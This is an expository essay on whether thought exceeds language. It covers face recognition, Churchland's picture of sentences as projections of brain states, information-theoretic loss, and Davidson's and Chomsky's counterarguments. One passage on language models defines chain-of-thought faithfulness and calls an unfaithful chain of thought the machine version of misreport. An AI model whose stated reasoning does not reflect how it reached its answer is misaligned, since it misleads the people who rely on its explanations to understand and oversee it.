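# Does thought exceed language? Sentences as summaries of richer internal states

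## What it means for thought to exceed language

People put their thoughts into sentences, and many also talk silently to themselves while they think, so some writers conclude that people think in the language they speak. Others hold that thinking happens in some other medium and that a sentence conveys only part of it. The philosopher Paul Churchland, for instance, treated sentences as lower-dimensional projections of much richer brain states. Defenders of expressibility disagree, holding that any thought a person can have could in principle be stated in a sentence.

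The dispute bears on a practical question: how much can a listener learn from words about what is going on inside the speaker? The question comes up whenever a witness describes a suspect or a patient describes a pain, and now also when language models, the programs behind chatbots, produce fluent accounts of their own reasoning.

"Thought exceeds language" can mean at least five things, and a person can reasonably accept some and reject the rest.

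### The face one cannot describe

Most people can find a friend in a crowd at a glance but would struggle to describe that friend well enough for a stranger to do the same. Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, used this as one of his main examples of knowledge that people have but cannot put into words. We can recognize a face among a thousand, "indeed among a million", he wrote, usually without knowing how we do it. He explained that the viewer relies on many clues without attending to any of them, because attention goes to the face they make up. *Eyewitness Memory for Person Identification* similarly distinguishes the memory for distinctive features that people use to describe a face from the non-verbal knowledge of the whole face that they use to identify it.

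In *Let's talk about faces*, Tyler, Towler and colleagues (2022) tested how well people can match faces from descriptions. They sat 51 pairs of students on either side of a screen and gave each student one photograph. By talking alone, each pair had to decide whether their photographs showed the same person. They were right 72% of the time, compared with 81% for students who could see both photographs side by side. The whole difference came from photographs of two different people, where accuracy fell from 77% to 58%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers suspect that a student who hears a feature described tends to agree that their own photograph has it too. In a further experiment, 410 people read written descriptions and chose among four similar-looking faces. They picked the right one 62% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

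Robin Kramer and Georgina Gous found less encouraging results when they had people describe a face to a partner, who then looked for it in a line-up. *Dr Georgina Gous publishes new paper investigating facial descriptions* (2020), from Gous's research group at the University of Lincoln, reports that partners were correct 73% of the time when the line-up contained the same photograph the describer had seen, and 22% when it contained a different photograph of the same person. Words don't explain all of that drop, because people are poor at recognising that two photographs show the same stranger.

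These experiments all used strangers' faces, but Polanyi was writing about faces we know. *Different types of facial description alter the confidence–accuracy relationship* notes that people recognise familiar faces reliably, even in bad light or after years of ageing, but do much worse with unfamiliar ones. The gap between recognising and describing is therefore probably wider for a friend's face than these figures suggest. Still, people can convey a fair amount of a face in words, so "cannot describe" is a matter of degree.

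### Five claims

The claims that people run together are these:

- Format: thinking does not use the format of a natural language such as English or Japanese.
- Surplus: the speaker's internal state carries more than the sentence does.
- Variation: two people who say the same sentence are in different internal states.
- Inexpressibility: no sentence could state some thoughts, however long the speaker had.
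- Misreport: speakers give wrong accounts of their own internal states.

A remembered face is a strong example of surplus. Someone who describes a man as "long face, grey eyes, a bit like my uncle" knows more about his looks than that. The example does not support misreport, because a person who says "I'd know him anywhere but I can't describe him" is right about themselves. It does not establish inexpressibility either, since a better describer might have conveyed more of the same face. Tyler and colleagues found some evidence of this. People with exceptional face recognition wrote descriptions that led readers to the right face 65% of the time, compared with 60% for descriptions by ordinary writers.

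Surplus can also be true when format is false. Suppose a woman weighs a job offer by running through forty English sentences in her head, about the salary, the commute and her present boss, and then says, "I'll take it." Her state contained far more than the sentence she spoke, but all of it was in English. It was also all expressible, because she could have said the other sentences aloud.

Small sums may be the reverse case, where the thought has a non-linguistic format but no surplus content that the sentence leaves out. In *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) point out that people can compress the sight of nine objects into the word "nine", but that the numeral 9, which is not a word of any spoken language, works just as well. They add that mathematical reasoning does not activate the brain's language areas. A person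 may therefore add four and five without using English, and "four plus five is nine" still states their whole conclusion.

The view that thought needs language, which the format claim denies, has stronger and weaker versions. Fedorenko and colleagues sort them by four questions. Does all thinking need language, or only some kinds? Are words necessary, or do they merely make thinking faster and more accurate? Is the relevant feature shared by all languages, or particular to some? Do words matter only while a child's abilities develop, or in adults as well? An experiment that refutes the strongest answer to each question still leaves many weaker views possible.

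Studies of word meanings provide direct evidence of variation. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked some 1,800 Americans questions like "Which is more similar to a finch, a whale or a penguin?", half of them about animals and half about politicians. Each participant judged 36 pairs twice. People agreed with their own earlier answers 88% of the time, so they were not guessing, but two people picked at random agreed only half the time. From the way the answers clustered, the researchers estimate that at least ten to thirty measurably different meanings exist for common nouns in the population. Participants were largely unaware of these differences. Over most of the range of actual agreement, they expected about two thirds of other people to agree with them. *Avoiding Conflict* argues that speakers can coordinate well enough without sharing a concept,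 so they may rarely discover that their concepts differ.

Marti and colleagues measured only judgements, not brain activity. Their participants also fell into groups, which counts against the stronger claim that every person's concept is unique.

Variation usually comes with surplus. If two people understand "finch" differently, the word leaves out that difference. But two computers can store the same photograph in different file formats, so that their memories differ while holding the same picture. Two brains might differ in that way too, and the claim of variation would then be true but rather uninteresting. Surplus can also occur without variation. Two copies of a chess program, given the same position, run the same million calculations and print the same move, which leaves out most of what they calculated.

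Misreport concerns error, whereas the other claims concern format or loss. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, showed students a filmed interview with a teacher who had a European accent. Half saw him being warm and enthusiastic, and half saw him being rigid and distrustful. The second group liked him less, and most of them also found his looks, mannerisms and accent irritating, although these were essentially the same in both films. They said that his accent and mannerisms had made them dislike him, but the comparison between the groups showed that disliking him had made them find these traits irritating. Psychologists call a sincere but mistaken explanation like this confabulation.

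The true explanation, "I disliked his accent because I disliked him," is a short English sentence, so difficulty putting it into words does not explain the misreport. Nisbett and Wilson reverse Polanyi's point and conclude that people sometimes tell more than they can know. They also concede that their experiments do not rule out people reporting such causes correctly, for example if they were coached or interrupted at the right moment.

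Inexpressibility is the most demanding of the five. If no possible sentence can express some thought, then nobody thinks it in English and any sentence about it leaves something out, so format and surplus must both hold, at least for that thought. Misreport need not hold, because a mystic who says only that words fail her may be giving an accurate report.

### What counts as thought

Fedorenko and colleagues use "thought" broadly to mean knowledge of the world and reasoning over that knowledge. In everyday terms, this means reasoning, judging, planning and imagining. Working out a sum and deciding that the man across the street is an old friend both count as thought, but regulating one's breathing does not.

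It is harder to decide whether processing that never reaches consciousness should count as thought. If all of it counts, format and surplus are close to certain even without experiments. Nisbett and Wilson remark that it would be absurd to ask people how far they relied on converging lines when they judged a distance, and nobody supposes that the visual system does this processing in English. If only conscious thinking counts, the case that thought does not exceed language is much stronger, since a good deal of conscious thinking seems to come in words. But the evidence is then weaker, because researchers learn about conscious thoughts mainly by asking people to describe them, and the reliability of such descriptions is itself in dispute.

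Nisbett and Wilson borrow an example from the psychologist George Miller. When people are asked for their mother's maiden name, it comes to them at once, but when asked how they found it, they can only say that it just came to them. They are conscious of the name and can state it completely in one word, but they are not conscious of the search that produced it and cannot describe it. Whether the thought exceeded the answer therefore depends on whether the search counts as part of the thought.

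The most workable policy is to count unconscious processing as thought when it carries out reasoning, judging, planning or imagining, and to exclude early sensory processing and bodily control. Recognising a friend then counts because it is a judgement, even though the steps behind it are unconscious. But a critic who uses "thought" to mean only conscious thought may accept every result about those steps without changing their position.

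### The terms and the evidence

Much of the evidence about format concerns the language network, a set of frontal and temporal brain areas, usually on the left, that respond when people understand or produce words and sentences. Fedorenko and colleagues stress that it responds to speech, writing and sign, which suggests that it processes language itself rather than sounds. Aphasia is the loss of the ability to produce or understand language after brain damage, and doctors call it severe or global when almost none of that ability remains. If a kind of thinking depends on words, a person who loses words to aphasia should also lose that kind of thinking.

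Researchers use functional brain imaging to look for the same dependence in healthy people. The usual method, functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), measures changes in blood oxygen that follow nerve cell activity. The signal peaks about five seconds after the activity, by which time a speaker may have finished one sentence and begun the next, and each point in the image combines signals from hundreds of thousands of cells. So fMRI is good at showing which areas are more active during a task but poor at following a thought from moment to moment.

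The terms "language of thought" and "inner speech" sound alike but mean different things. The language of thought is a hypothetical inner code that has sentence-like structure but is not English or any other spoken language. Someone who believes in it can accept the format claim and still think that thoughts are built rather like sentences. Inner speech is the experience of silently saying words to oneself. It is the most natural reason to believe that people think in their own language, but it is a weak one. MIT News' *What is language for?* reports Fedorenko's view that an inner voice which seems to narrate a person's thoughts is no evidence that people use language to think. The voice could be a commentary on thinking that happens elsewhere.

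The terms are more exact for language models. A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As it processes each token, it computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, at each layer of the network, and uses the last activation to assign a probability to every possible next token. If the model chooses among 100,000 tokens, each choice can carry at most about 17 bits of information (the base-2 logarithm of 100,000). A single activation may consist of several thousand numbers, so it has room for more information than the token, but only measurement can show what that extra information is. A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. It is faithful to the degree that it reflects the computation that produced the answer, so an unfaithful chain of thought is the machine version of misreport.

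Of the five claims, inexpressibility is the hardest to test. A failed description shows only that one speaker failed on one occasion, and no experiment can try every possible sentence, so the claim has to be judged mostly by argument. The other four can be tested with several kinds of evidence.

| Kind of evidence | Claims it can test | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking in people with severe aphasia | Format | The patients had language for years before they lost it |
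| Brain imaging during reasoning | Format | Quiet language areas do not reveal what code other areas use |
| Comparisons between brains | Variation | Different activity may carry the same information |
| Infants and animals | Format | Learning a language may still change thinking later |
| Reports of inner experience | Format, surplus | The method relies on reports that may themselves be wrong |
| Experiments on describing and explaining | Surplus, variation, misreport | A poor description does not prove that a better one is impossible |
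| Measurements inside language models | Surplus, misreport | Results may not carry over to people |

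## The argument that sentences are projections of richer brain states

When a woman takes an umbrella to work, most people would say she did it because she believed it would rain and wanted to stay dry. Paul Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, called this everyday way of explaining people "folk psychology" and regarded it as a theory that, like any other, could be false. It explains what people do by their beliefs, desires and fears, and identifies each of these with a sentence, as in "she believes *that it will rain*". Churchland thought a finished neuroscience might well find nothing in the brain that matches these states, and he described three ways this could happen. His picture of the sentence as a projection comes from the first.

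### A solid and its shadow

Churchland imagined that research had produced a new theory of what brains do, in animals as well as people. Under this theory, a person has a set of complex states at any moment. Each state is a "solid", a shape in an abstract space of four or five dimensions, and the theory's laws describe how the solids move, interact and change. Nobody could list all the relevant solids exactly, but rough approximations would predict behaviour well, at least in the short term.

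In the story, any statement that a speaker would confidently accept, such as "The shop shuts at six," is a one-dimensional projection of one of the solids. The projection passes through Wernicke's and Broca's areas, two brain regions long linked to language, and lands on what Churchland calls the "idiosyncratic surface" of the speaker's language. A projection maps many dimensions onto fewer, as a shadow does. A tin can casts a round shadow when the light shines along its length and a rectangular one when the light comes from the side, so neither shadow is enough to work out the can's shape.

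A sentence depends on the speaker's brain state as a shadow depends on the solid that casts it, so it carries enough real information about that state to be useful for communication. Someone who hears "The shop shuts at six" can predict that the speaker will start to hurry at half past five. But the sentence leaves out most of the state, and the theory's laws apply to the whole state. A ball and an upright tin can both cast round shadows under a lamp. If someone tips them sideways, the ball's shadow stays round and the can's becomes a rectangle, and a person who studied only shadows could not work out why. Churchland thought a science of beliefs would be in the same position. It would capture just enough surface structure to keep going, as alchemy did, without finding the real laws.

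Churchland's scenarios were speculative. He asked his readers to indulge their "lack of actual substance", and he invented the four or five dimensions. He wanted to show that people can at least conceive of a mind that does not consist of beliefs, but he needed evidence about brains to show that human minds are actually like that.

The story combines several of the claims in "thought exceeds language". The solids are not in sentence format, they contain more than the sentence does, and the word "idiosyncratic" suggests that the way they are turned into words differs between speakers. But Churchland did not claim that the solids are inexpressible. The scientists in his story describe them in the vocabulary of their theory, and he imagines ordinary people learning that vocabulary and using it about themselves. In his second story, people give up natural language for an invented one that makes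 communication about ten times as efficient. His complaint is therefore about the languages people speak now.

### Why a brain might not work in sentences

Churchland's main biological argument is that language comes late. Children's brains can already do a great deal before they learn to speak, and evolution first shaped those brains for many other purposes. He therefore saw no reason to model all thinking on one learned skill. He also argued that if learning consists of storing and rearranging sentence-like beliefs, it is hard to see how an infant learns to have such beliefs in the first place. The philosopher Jerry Fodor's answer was that infants are born with a language of thought.

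The late arrival of language makes it likely that some thinking happens without any spoken language. It is weaker evidence about how adults think, because people may come to think in a skill they learned late. Bookkeeping is also learned late, but an accountant doing the books may well be thinking in figures.

Patricia Churchland and Terrence Sejnowski (1990), in *Neural Representation and Neural Computation*, added an argument about speed. People can recognise an object or answer a simple true-or-false question in about half a second. Nerve cells need roughly five milliseconds for each step, which leaves time for only about a hundred steps in a row. A computer program that executes one instruction at a time could do very little in a hundred steps, so the brain must be doing many things at once. This counts against the idea that people recognise a chair by working through a chain of inner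 sentences. It is only weak evidence against inner sentences in slower kinds of thinking, such as filling in a tax return, where there is time to work through them one by one.

The processes that produce a sentence must have some structure, but it need not resemble grammar or logic. Patricia Churchland and Sejnowski compare the natural assumption that something sentence-like must produce sentences to an old mistake about reproduction. Some early biologists could not see how a complete baby could develop from a sperm and an egg, so they concluded that the sperm contained a tiny complete human. The sperm and egg do have structure, but it is mostly DNA, which looks nothing like a baby.

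The Churchlands propose instead that brains represent things by position in a state space, which has one dimension for each measured quantity, so that a single point gives the whole state of the system. Paul Churchland (1986), in *Some Reductive Strategies in Cognitive Neurobiology*, proposed this as a general account of how brains represent and compute. His simplest example is taste, which appears in a transcription, apparently of the same paper, that Leitl (1997) posted to a mailing list as *Paul M. Churchland end (IV)*.

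In this example the mouth has four sets of receptors, for sweet, sour, salty and bitter. Each has its own pathway to the brain, so the activity levels in the four pathways place a taste at one point in a four-dimensional space. A sweet taste is high on one dimension and low on the other three. Two tastes seem alike when their points are close together. If a person can distinguish ten levels on each dimension, they can distinguish 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 tastes, and English has far fewer words for them. The numbers are only illustrative, and most researchers now count savoury as a fifth basic taste. Churchland makes the same calculation for faces. Twenty features with five levels each would give about 95 trillion distinguishable faces, more than enough for Polanyi's viewer to pick one face out of a million.

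More recent work gives this picture some support. According to *Quality space computations for consciousness* (Fleming and Shea, 2024), findings suggest that similarities between patterns of brain activity can explain how similar people find sensations such as colours.

Patricia Churchland and Sejnowski could examine such a space directly in NETtalk, a small neural network that learned to pronounce written English. It had 309 processing units, 80 of them in a middle layer between the letters coming in and the sounds going out. Its programmers gave it no pronunciation rules. After training, researchers averaged the middle layer's activity for each of 79 pairings of a letter with a sound, such as *c* with a hard "k", which gave 79 points in an 80-dimensional space. The vowels lay in one region and the consonants in another, and among the vowels, pairings that involved the same letter lay together.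 The network had organised what it learned about pronunciation without storing anything that looks like a rule.

NETtalk shows that this kind of representation works for one task. It provides little evidence about how people read, and its makers presented it as a demonstration of what networks can do rather than a model of the brain.

Churchland also used state spaces to extend his idea of projection from sentences to beliefs. Almost anyone would immediately agree that a teapot is smaller than a cathedral, though few people can have stored that belief in advance. The passage that Leitl transcribed compares this with a hologram, which shows a different picture from every angle without storing each picture separately. Churchland suggested that a belief may likewise be just an arbitrary "slice" of a deeper body of information, though he called these remarks highly speculative. *Brainwork* (2013),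 a review of his work, draws out the consequence that the knowledge people can state in sentences is only a small and rather unusual part of what they know.

If thoughts are points in a space, words could be names for regions of it. Bickle, Mandik and Landreth (2019), in their *Supplement to The Philosophy of Neuroscience*, illustrate this view of concepts with a diagram adapted from Churchland. In the diagram, a surface divides the space into two regions, one for each concept, with a typical example at the centre of each. Using the word for a concept identifies the region a point is in but not its position within that region, and the amount of information lost can be calculated.

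### What a colour word leaves out

Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s, measures information in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The entropy of a state X, written H(X), is the average number of bits needed to specify which state it is. If a speaker in state X sends a message M, the information that the message conveys about the state is I(X;M). Two formulas are enough for the argument:

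I(X;M) ≤ H(M)

H(X|M) = H(X) − I(X;M)

A message cannot convey more information than it contains. The loss is H(X|M), the uncertainty about the state that remains after the listener has heard the message.

Suppose a woman is looking at one of 1,024 equally likely shades of paint. Identifying the shade takes ten yes-or-no questions, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so H(X) is 10 bits. She describes it with one of eleven basic colour words, such as "green" or "brown". Eleven words can carry at most 3.46 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 11), so her description loses at least 6.54 bits. If the words divide the shades equally, her listener still has about 93 shades to choose from.

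The loss is usually greater, because words do not divide the shades equally. If "green" covered half of them and the other ten words shared the rest equally, the average message would carry 2.66 bits and the loss would be 7.34 bits.

She can recover some of it by saying more. The table assumes that each longer description divides the shades as evenly as possible.

| Description | Possible messages | Most it can convey (bits) | Least it can lose (bits) | Shades left |
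|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 11 colour words | 11 | 3.46 | 6.54 | 93 |
| The same, with one of 4 words such as "pale" | 44 | 5.46 | 4.54 | 23 |
| The same, with one of 4 comparisons such as "like moss" | 176 | 7.46 | 2.54 | 6 |
| A number from a numbered paint chart | 1,024 | 10 | 0 | 1 |

In the last row, the short phrase "Number 618" loses nothing, provided that both people have the chart and the speaker can find her shade on it. The loss in the first row therefore comes from a small vocabulary and does not show that some shades cannot be expressed in language.

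### Two hundred million bits a second

In his third story, Churchland compared the capacity of speech with that of the corpus callosum, the bundle of about 200 million nerve fibres through which the two halves of the brain mainly communicate. He assumed that each fibre can be in one of two states each second, which he called a most conservative estimate, and so put the bundle's capacity at more than 200 million bits a second. He put the capacity of spoken English at less than 500 bits a second. He then imagined linking people's brains by radio in a similar way, which might make speech obsolete. People linked this way would understand one another "intimately and efficiently, but not propositionally".

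Later estimates put speech far below 500 bits a second. In *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (2019), Christophe Coupé and colleagues analysed recordings of people reading aloud in 17 languages and estimated that speech conveys about 39 bits a second. Some languages pack more information into each syllable, but their speakers tend to produce fewer syllables a second. At 39 bits a second, a person would have to talk for about two months without stopping to send what Churchland's cable could in principle carry in one second.

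*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, 2025) estimates the rate for human behaviour in general at only about 10 bits a second, using examples such as typing and video games. The figure for speech is higher mainly because Coupé and colleagues measured how unpredictable each syllable is given only the one before it. A listener who has followed the whole conversation can predict each syllable much better, so it gives them less information.

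The low figure for behaviour weakens the comparison as an argument about language. A chess player who silently moves a bishop also reveals very little of her brain activity. If everything people do conveys so little, speech is no worse than other behaviour and may be one of the better channels.

Churchland's larger number also has problems. The corpus callosum could carry 200 million bits a second only if every fibre varied independently and spent equal time in its two states. A thousand fibres that always fire together carry only as much information as one. Churchland mentions people who are born without a corpus callosum and have little or no difficulty in everyday behaviour. He takes this to mean that their hemispheres have learned to use less direct pathways, but it also suggests that ordinary thinking may not need nearly that much capacity.

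### Losses before anyone speaks

Ji, Elmoznino, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Richness and Ineffability for Phenomenally Conscious States*, used the same formulas to explain why experience seems so hard to describe. They define the richness of an experience as its entropy, H(X), and its ineffability as H(X|Y), the information lost by a later stage of processing Y, such as a spoken report. On this definition, ineffability is a matter of degree and needs no non-physical explanation. They add that a picture worth a thousand words can be described in a thousand words, so a rich experience need not be ineffable.

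In their model, the loss happens in several stages. A sight or sound sets off many processes in the brain, which determine what enters working memory, the small store that holds whatever a person is attending to. The spoken report then draws on working memory. Activity in working memory changes until it settles into a stable pattern, called an attractor. Many different starting states lead to the same attractor, so once the activity has settled, the system no longer holds the exact state it started from.

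The Necker cube, a line drawing that people can see in either of two orientations, illustrates this. Viewers see one orientation at a time, never a blend, and they switch between them suddenly.

Ji and colleagues also describe an artificial network that David Sussillo and Omri Barak trained on a simple memory task. The network received brief positive or negative pulses on three channels and had to keep indicating the sign of the latest pulse on each. The trained network had eight attractors, one for each of the eight possible combinations of signs. Learning which attractor it has reached therefore provides at most 3 bits of information, however complicated the path to it.

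For people, this means that a longer description can add only details the speaker can still see or remember. The woman with the paint could keep adding words because she still had the shade in front of her. A witness who remembers only that a man was tall and had a beard can't recover the shape of his nose by talking longer. So a listener who hears a vague description can't tell whether the speaker lacks the words or has lost the details.

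A short word can also call up a great deal. In the model, a name can push a brain that already knows the face into the rich pattern that represents the face. How much a word conveys therefore depends heavily on what the listener has already learned.

Shannon's measure works badly for communication between two people, as an example from Ji and colleagues shows. Whenever Alice thinks and talks about tennis, Bob almost always thinks about Beethoven. Someone who knew this pattern could work out Alice's thought from Bob's, so the loss by Shannon's measure is low, even though Bob has completely misunderstood her. Ji and colleagues therefore prefer a measure devised by the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, the length of the shortest computer program that would produce one state when given the other. By that measure, Alice's and Bob's thoughts are far apart. They also report a proof that links greater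 cognitive differences between two people to greater ineffability between them. *Now is the time* extends the idea to conversation, where differences in how people think add to what language itself loses.

Their model does not specify whether the conscious experience is the whole path through the space, the momentary states along it, or the attractor at the end. Philosophers disagree about this. Some think people are conscious of far more than working memory can hold, and others think consciousness is no richer than working memory. If the second group is right, the details that disappear on the way to the attractor were never part of conscious experience, and speech loses much less of that experience than people suppose.

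Difficulty in describing an experience may not be a sign of richness. Metzinger and Walde discuss a theory by the philosopher Zoltán Jakab, who argues that people can describe a state when it has parts in some arrangement, because a sentence can reproduce that arrangement. For example, they can describe a room by going through the furniture. On his account, a plain sensation of red has no such parts, so there is nothing for a sentence to reproduce. People's inability to describe the redness of red is therefore consistent both with Jakab's account, in which the sensation represents too little information, and with that of Ji and colleagues, in which it contains too much.

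### Whether the missing information belongs to the thought

The formula H(X|M) counts everything the message leaves out about the state, including what has nothing to do with the thought. Suppose the brain of the woman looking at the paint also contains a million fluctuations, each as random as a coin toss. Her state now has an entropy of 1,000,010 bits, and a perfect description of the colour leaves out a million of them. But she knows no more about the colour than before, and her description omits nothing she knows about it.

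A better measure is H(T|M), the part of the thought T that the message M leaves out, rather than H(X|M), the part of the full brain state X that it leaves out. H(T|M) can be zero even when H(X|M) is enormous, so a large loss from the brain state does not by itself show that the sentence has lost any of the thought. If the woman is only wondering whether the paint is light enough for a dark hallway, "yes" fully reports her conclusion. But if she is trying to match a faded curtain, even "pale green, like moss" leaves out a lot that matters to her.

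Neural entropy is also a poor guide to how much an experience contains. *The Complex Brain Hypothesis* (2026) points out that it can be high both in experiences that are full of content and in experiences that are almost empty. The paper hypothesizes that richness depends instead on the complexity of the brain's model of reality, meaning how many elements the model uses and how much weight it gives them.

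An experiment on mice that Ji and colleagues cite shows how little information a drastic summary can lose. Brice Bathellier and colleagues found that small groups of cells in the auditory cortex each have one to three distinct response patterns and jump between them. They trained a simple program to identify which sound a mouse had heard. The program was right 86.2% of the time when given only each group's pattern, and 87.3% of the time when given the full activity. The extra detail barely helped to tell those sounds apart, though it might still matter for something else, such as how loud or recent the sound was.

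Two systems can also differ internally without differing much in what they have learned. Patricia Churchland and Sejnowski's colleagues trained NETtalk several times from different random starting points. Individual units behaved very differently across the trained networks, but the networks pronounced words about equally well and grouped their letters and sounds in similar ways. Whether the differences between human brains are of this kind has to be measured.

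But brain activity that doesn't show up in behaviour isn't always noise. Patricia Churchland (2026), in *Introduction to Issue of Principia on Neurophilosophy*, describes recordings from the part of the brain that controls movement. While an animal prepares to reach for something, cells there are active in ways that have no direct effect on the muscles. This "output-null" activity influences the later activity that does drive the muscles, affects the speed of the reach, and seems to help trigger the movement. Thinking could work in a similar way. Considerations that never reach a speaker's sentence might still affect what she says next, and in that case they would be part of the thought.

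The same research shows that a projection can be more informative than the thing projected. A recording from 100 cells is a path in a 100-dimensional space, and individual cells seem to behave almost haphazardly. Researchers therefore look for "factors", patterns of activity that many cells share, and use these to describe the whole group in far fewer dimensions. The organisation of the movement becomes visible only in this reduced description. Patricia Churchland compares a factor to the pressure of a gas, which is a property of the whole and not of any single particle. Whether a summary is worse for having fewer dimensions therefore depends on which ones it keeps.

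### Whether there are still beliefs

Paul Churchland wrote that if his first story came true, there would be no states of the kind that folk psychology describes, and so no beliefs. This does not follow from the fact that sentences leave things out. A thermometer reading leaves out almost everything about the air in a room, but the room still has a temperature. A belief that the shop shuts at six could likewise be a real but coarse feature of the brain, shared by thousands of different detailed states.

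Stein (2014) has considerable sympathy for Churchland's position, but concedes in *The View from Vector Space* that a pattern of activity in a state space can still be true or false of the world. If a man's brain represents him as lying on a brown couch, the representation is correct when he is lying on one and incorrect when he isn't. This helps the defender of belief, because a state that represents the world as being a certain way, and can be wrong about it, already has much of what people mean by a belief.

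Patricia Churchland and Sejnowski also take a milder position than the 1981 paper. They point out that physicists explained light as electromagnetic radiation without concluding that there was no light. A new theory may keep, revise or drop the old categories, and only evidence can show which.

Paul Churchland replies that his case never depended only on the information lost in projection. He argued that folk psychology explains almost nothing about sleep, mental illness, memory or learning, has made no real progress since Sophocles, and fits badly with the rest of biology. These are reasons to expect a better theory, but a theory that fails to explain sleep can still correctly explain why someone takes an umbrella. Churchland also concedes that people explain and predict one another's behaviour with remarkable success, though he suspects that this comes partly from applying the theory selectively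 and forcing the facts to fit. But someone who studied only shadows would make wrong predictions whenever a can fell over, while people who rely on talk of beliefs manage to meet for lunch, run railways and win at poker. On present evidence, belief looks less like a shadow than like temperature, which leaves out detail but still supports reliable predictions.

Nor has the neuroscience in his story arrived. Patricia Churchland's 2026 essay still calls the field "data rich and theory poor".

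Some critics argued that Churchland's view refutes itself, because to assert that there are no beliefs is to express a belief. He replied with an analogy that he credits to Patricia Churchland. A seventeenth-century doctor holds that living things differ from dead ones by containing a "vital spirit". When someone denies that vital spirit exists, the doctor answers that the speaker must then be dead, so his words are meaningless noise. The doctor has assumed the theory in dispute, and so have the critics. This is a fair reply to the charge of self-refutation, but Churchland still needs another account of what makes his own sentences meaningful.

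The outcome of this debate affects how far to trust what people say about their own minds. For Churchland, a person who reports a belief is applying a theory she learned as a child, so her report can be no more accurate than that theory. If folk psychology is false, even a careful and honest speaker misdescribes her own mind every time she says "I believe". Her report can be accurate if beliefs are real but coarse, though it may still leave out most of what her brain is doing.

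## Arguments that thought needs language or can always be stated

Paul Churchland suspected that beliefs, which people use sentences to identify, might not exist. The American philosopher Donald Davidson was sure that people have beliefs, but argued that a creature without a language could not have any. If he was right, no thinking is wholly independent of language.

### Davidson on belief

Davidson made his case mainly in two papers, "Thought and Talk" in 1975 and "Rational Animals" in 1982. "Rational Animals" discusses a story by the philosopher Norman Malcolm. A dog chases a cat towards an oak. At the last moment the cat swerves and climbs a maple, but the dog doesn't notice and scratches at the oak's trunk. Malcolm took the story to show that dogs think, since the obvious explanation is that the dog believes the cat is in the oak.

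Davidson doubted that anyone could justify such an explanation. Couto (2022), in *Can There be Thought Without Words?*, illustrates the difficulty with a dog whose owner is the President of the United States. When the dog wags his tail at the door, he might believe that his owner is home or that the President is home. A person could tell us which, but nothing the dog does settles it. Davidson added that a belief about trees requires many other beliefs about trees, for example that they have leaves and don't fly, and we can't check whether the dog has those either.

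These points concern our evidence. His main argument concerns belief itself:

1. A creature that thinks has beliefs.
2. A creature that has beliefs has the concept of belief.
3. A creature that has the concept of belief has a language.
4. Therefore, a creature that thinks has a language.

Davidson argued that having beliefs requires having the concept of belief, because beliefs can be false. He thought a creature that could not grasp the possibility of being wrong would only be reacting to things, as a thermostat does. He linked the concept to language through what he called triangulation. For example, when a child and a teacher look at a cow and the child says "horse", each is responding to both the cow and the other person. Davidson thought that only this kind of exchange gives a creature the idea of a shared world that its beliefs can get right or wrong.

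The best reply is to ask what having the concept of belief involves. *Davidson's Master Argument* distinguishes several answers. On a demanding one, it means understanding that other people can hold false beliefs, which children do not show on the standard tests until about four. But three-year-olds say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", and hardly anyone would deny that they have beliefs, so the premise that belief requires the concept of belief fails. Some psychologists think infants understand false beliefs before they can talk. If they are right, the premise that the concept requires language fails instead.

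An easier answer is that having the concept just means understanding that the world can differ from how one takes it to be. Davidson himself suggested surprise as the sign of this understanding, and infants too young to speak look longer when a toy that should be behind a screen turns out to be missing.

A defender of Davidson can say that a creature may look for a long time without recognising an error. Couto notes that Davidson later relied less on surprise and compared toilet training a child or a dog to fixing a bathtub so that it won't overflow. The training changes what the child does without teaching the child that anything was incorrect. But this defence makes belief harder to have, and Davidson needs a reason why every believer must meet this higher standard. A creature presumably has to believe things before it can have beliefs about its beliefs. Couto's solution is to read Davidson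 as a sceptic who held only that we could never confirm that a dog thinks. *Animals, thoughts and concepts* also rejects the argument from the concept of belief and concludes that animals can have simple thoughts.

Even a sound version of Davidson's argument would not refute most of the claims in "thought exceeds language". It would show that every thinker has a language, but a thinker could still have many thoughts that no sentence of that language captures. A fluent English speaker, for example, meets all of Davidson's conditions and may still be unable to describe her friend's face.

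### Language as an instrument of thought

The linguist Noam Chomsky and his followers hold that language is primarily an instrument of thought and only secondarily a means of communication. They use "language" to mean an internal system that builds structured expressions, and they regard spoken English and Japanese as outward forms of that system.

*Language as an instrument of thought* (Asoulin, 2016) separates a weak reading of the thesis in its title from a strong one. The weak reading is that people use language mainly to express thoughts, including to themselves. Churchland could accept that, because a thought that language only expresses may first exist in some other form. The strong reading is that language gives certain thoughts their structure, so nobody could have them without it. Asoulin defends the strong reading but rejects the idea that all thought needs language. Bees navigate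 by the sun and birds keep track of when food arrives, and he counts both as thinking. In his view, animals seem to lack the human ability to keep combining ideas into new ones, which he attributes to the mechanisms of language.

A critic can accept the difference between people and animals but argue that human thought may have become able to combine ideas freely first, and that language then made use of that ability.

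Chomsky's followers also argue from the design of language. Watumull quotes a version that Robert Berwick and Chomsky published in 2016:

1. If language were mainly for communication, its design would favour the listener when ease of understanding conflicts with simple computation.
2. In all known cases of conflict, simple computation wins.
3. Therefore, language evolved for thought.

Their main example is a question like "Which cat did Alice see?" The listener has to work out that "which cat" belongs after "see". "Which cat did Alice see which cat?" would be easier to interpret, but speakers leave out the second copy, and Berwick and Chomsky say that pronouncing it would greatly complicate the computation.

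This is weak evidence about thought. A shorter sentence also saves the speaker time and effort, and communication has to suit speakers as well as listeners. Fedorenko and colleagues argue that several properties of language suggest it is optimised for communication. On Chomsky's account, both copies are present in the internal structure and one is missing only from speech, so the example is mostly evidence about speaking.

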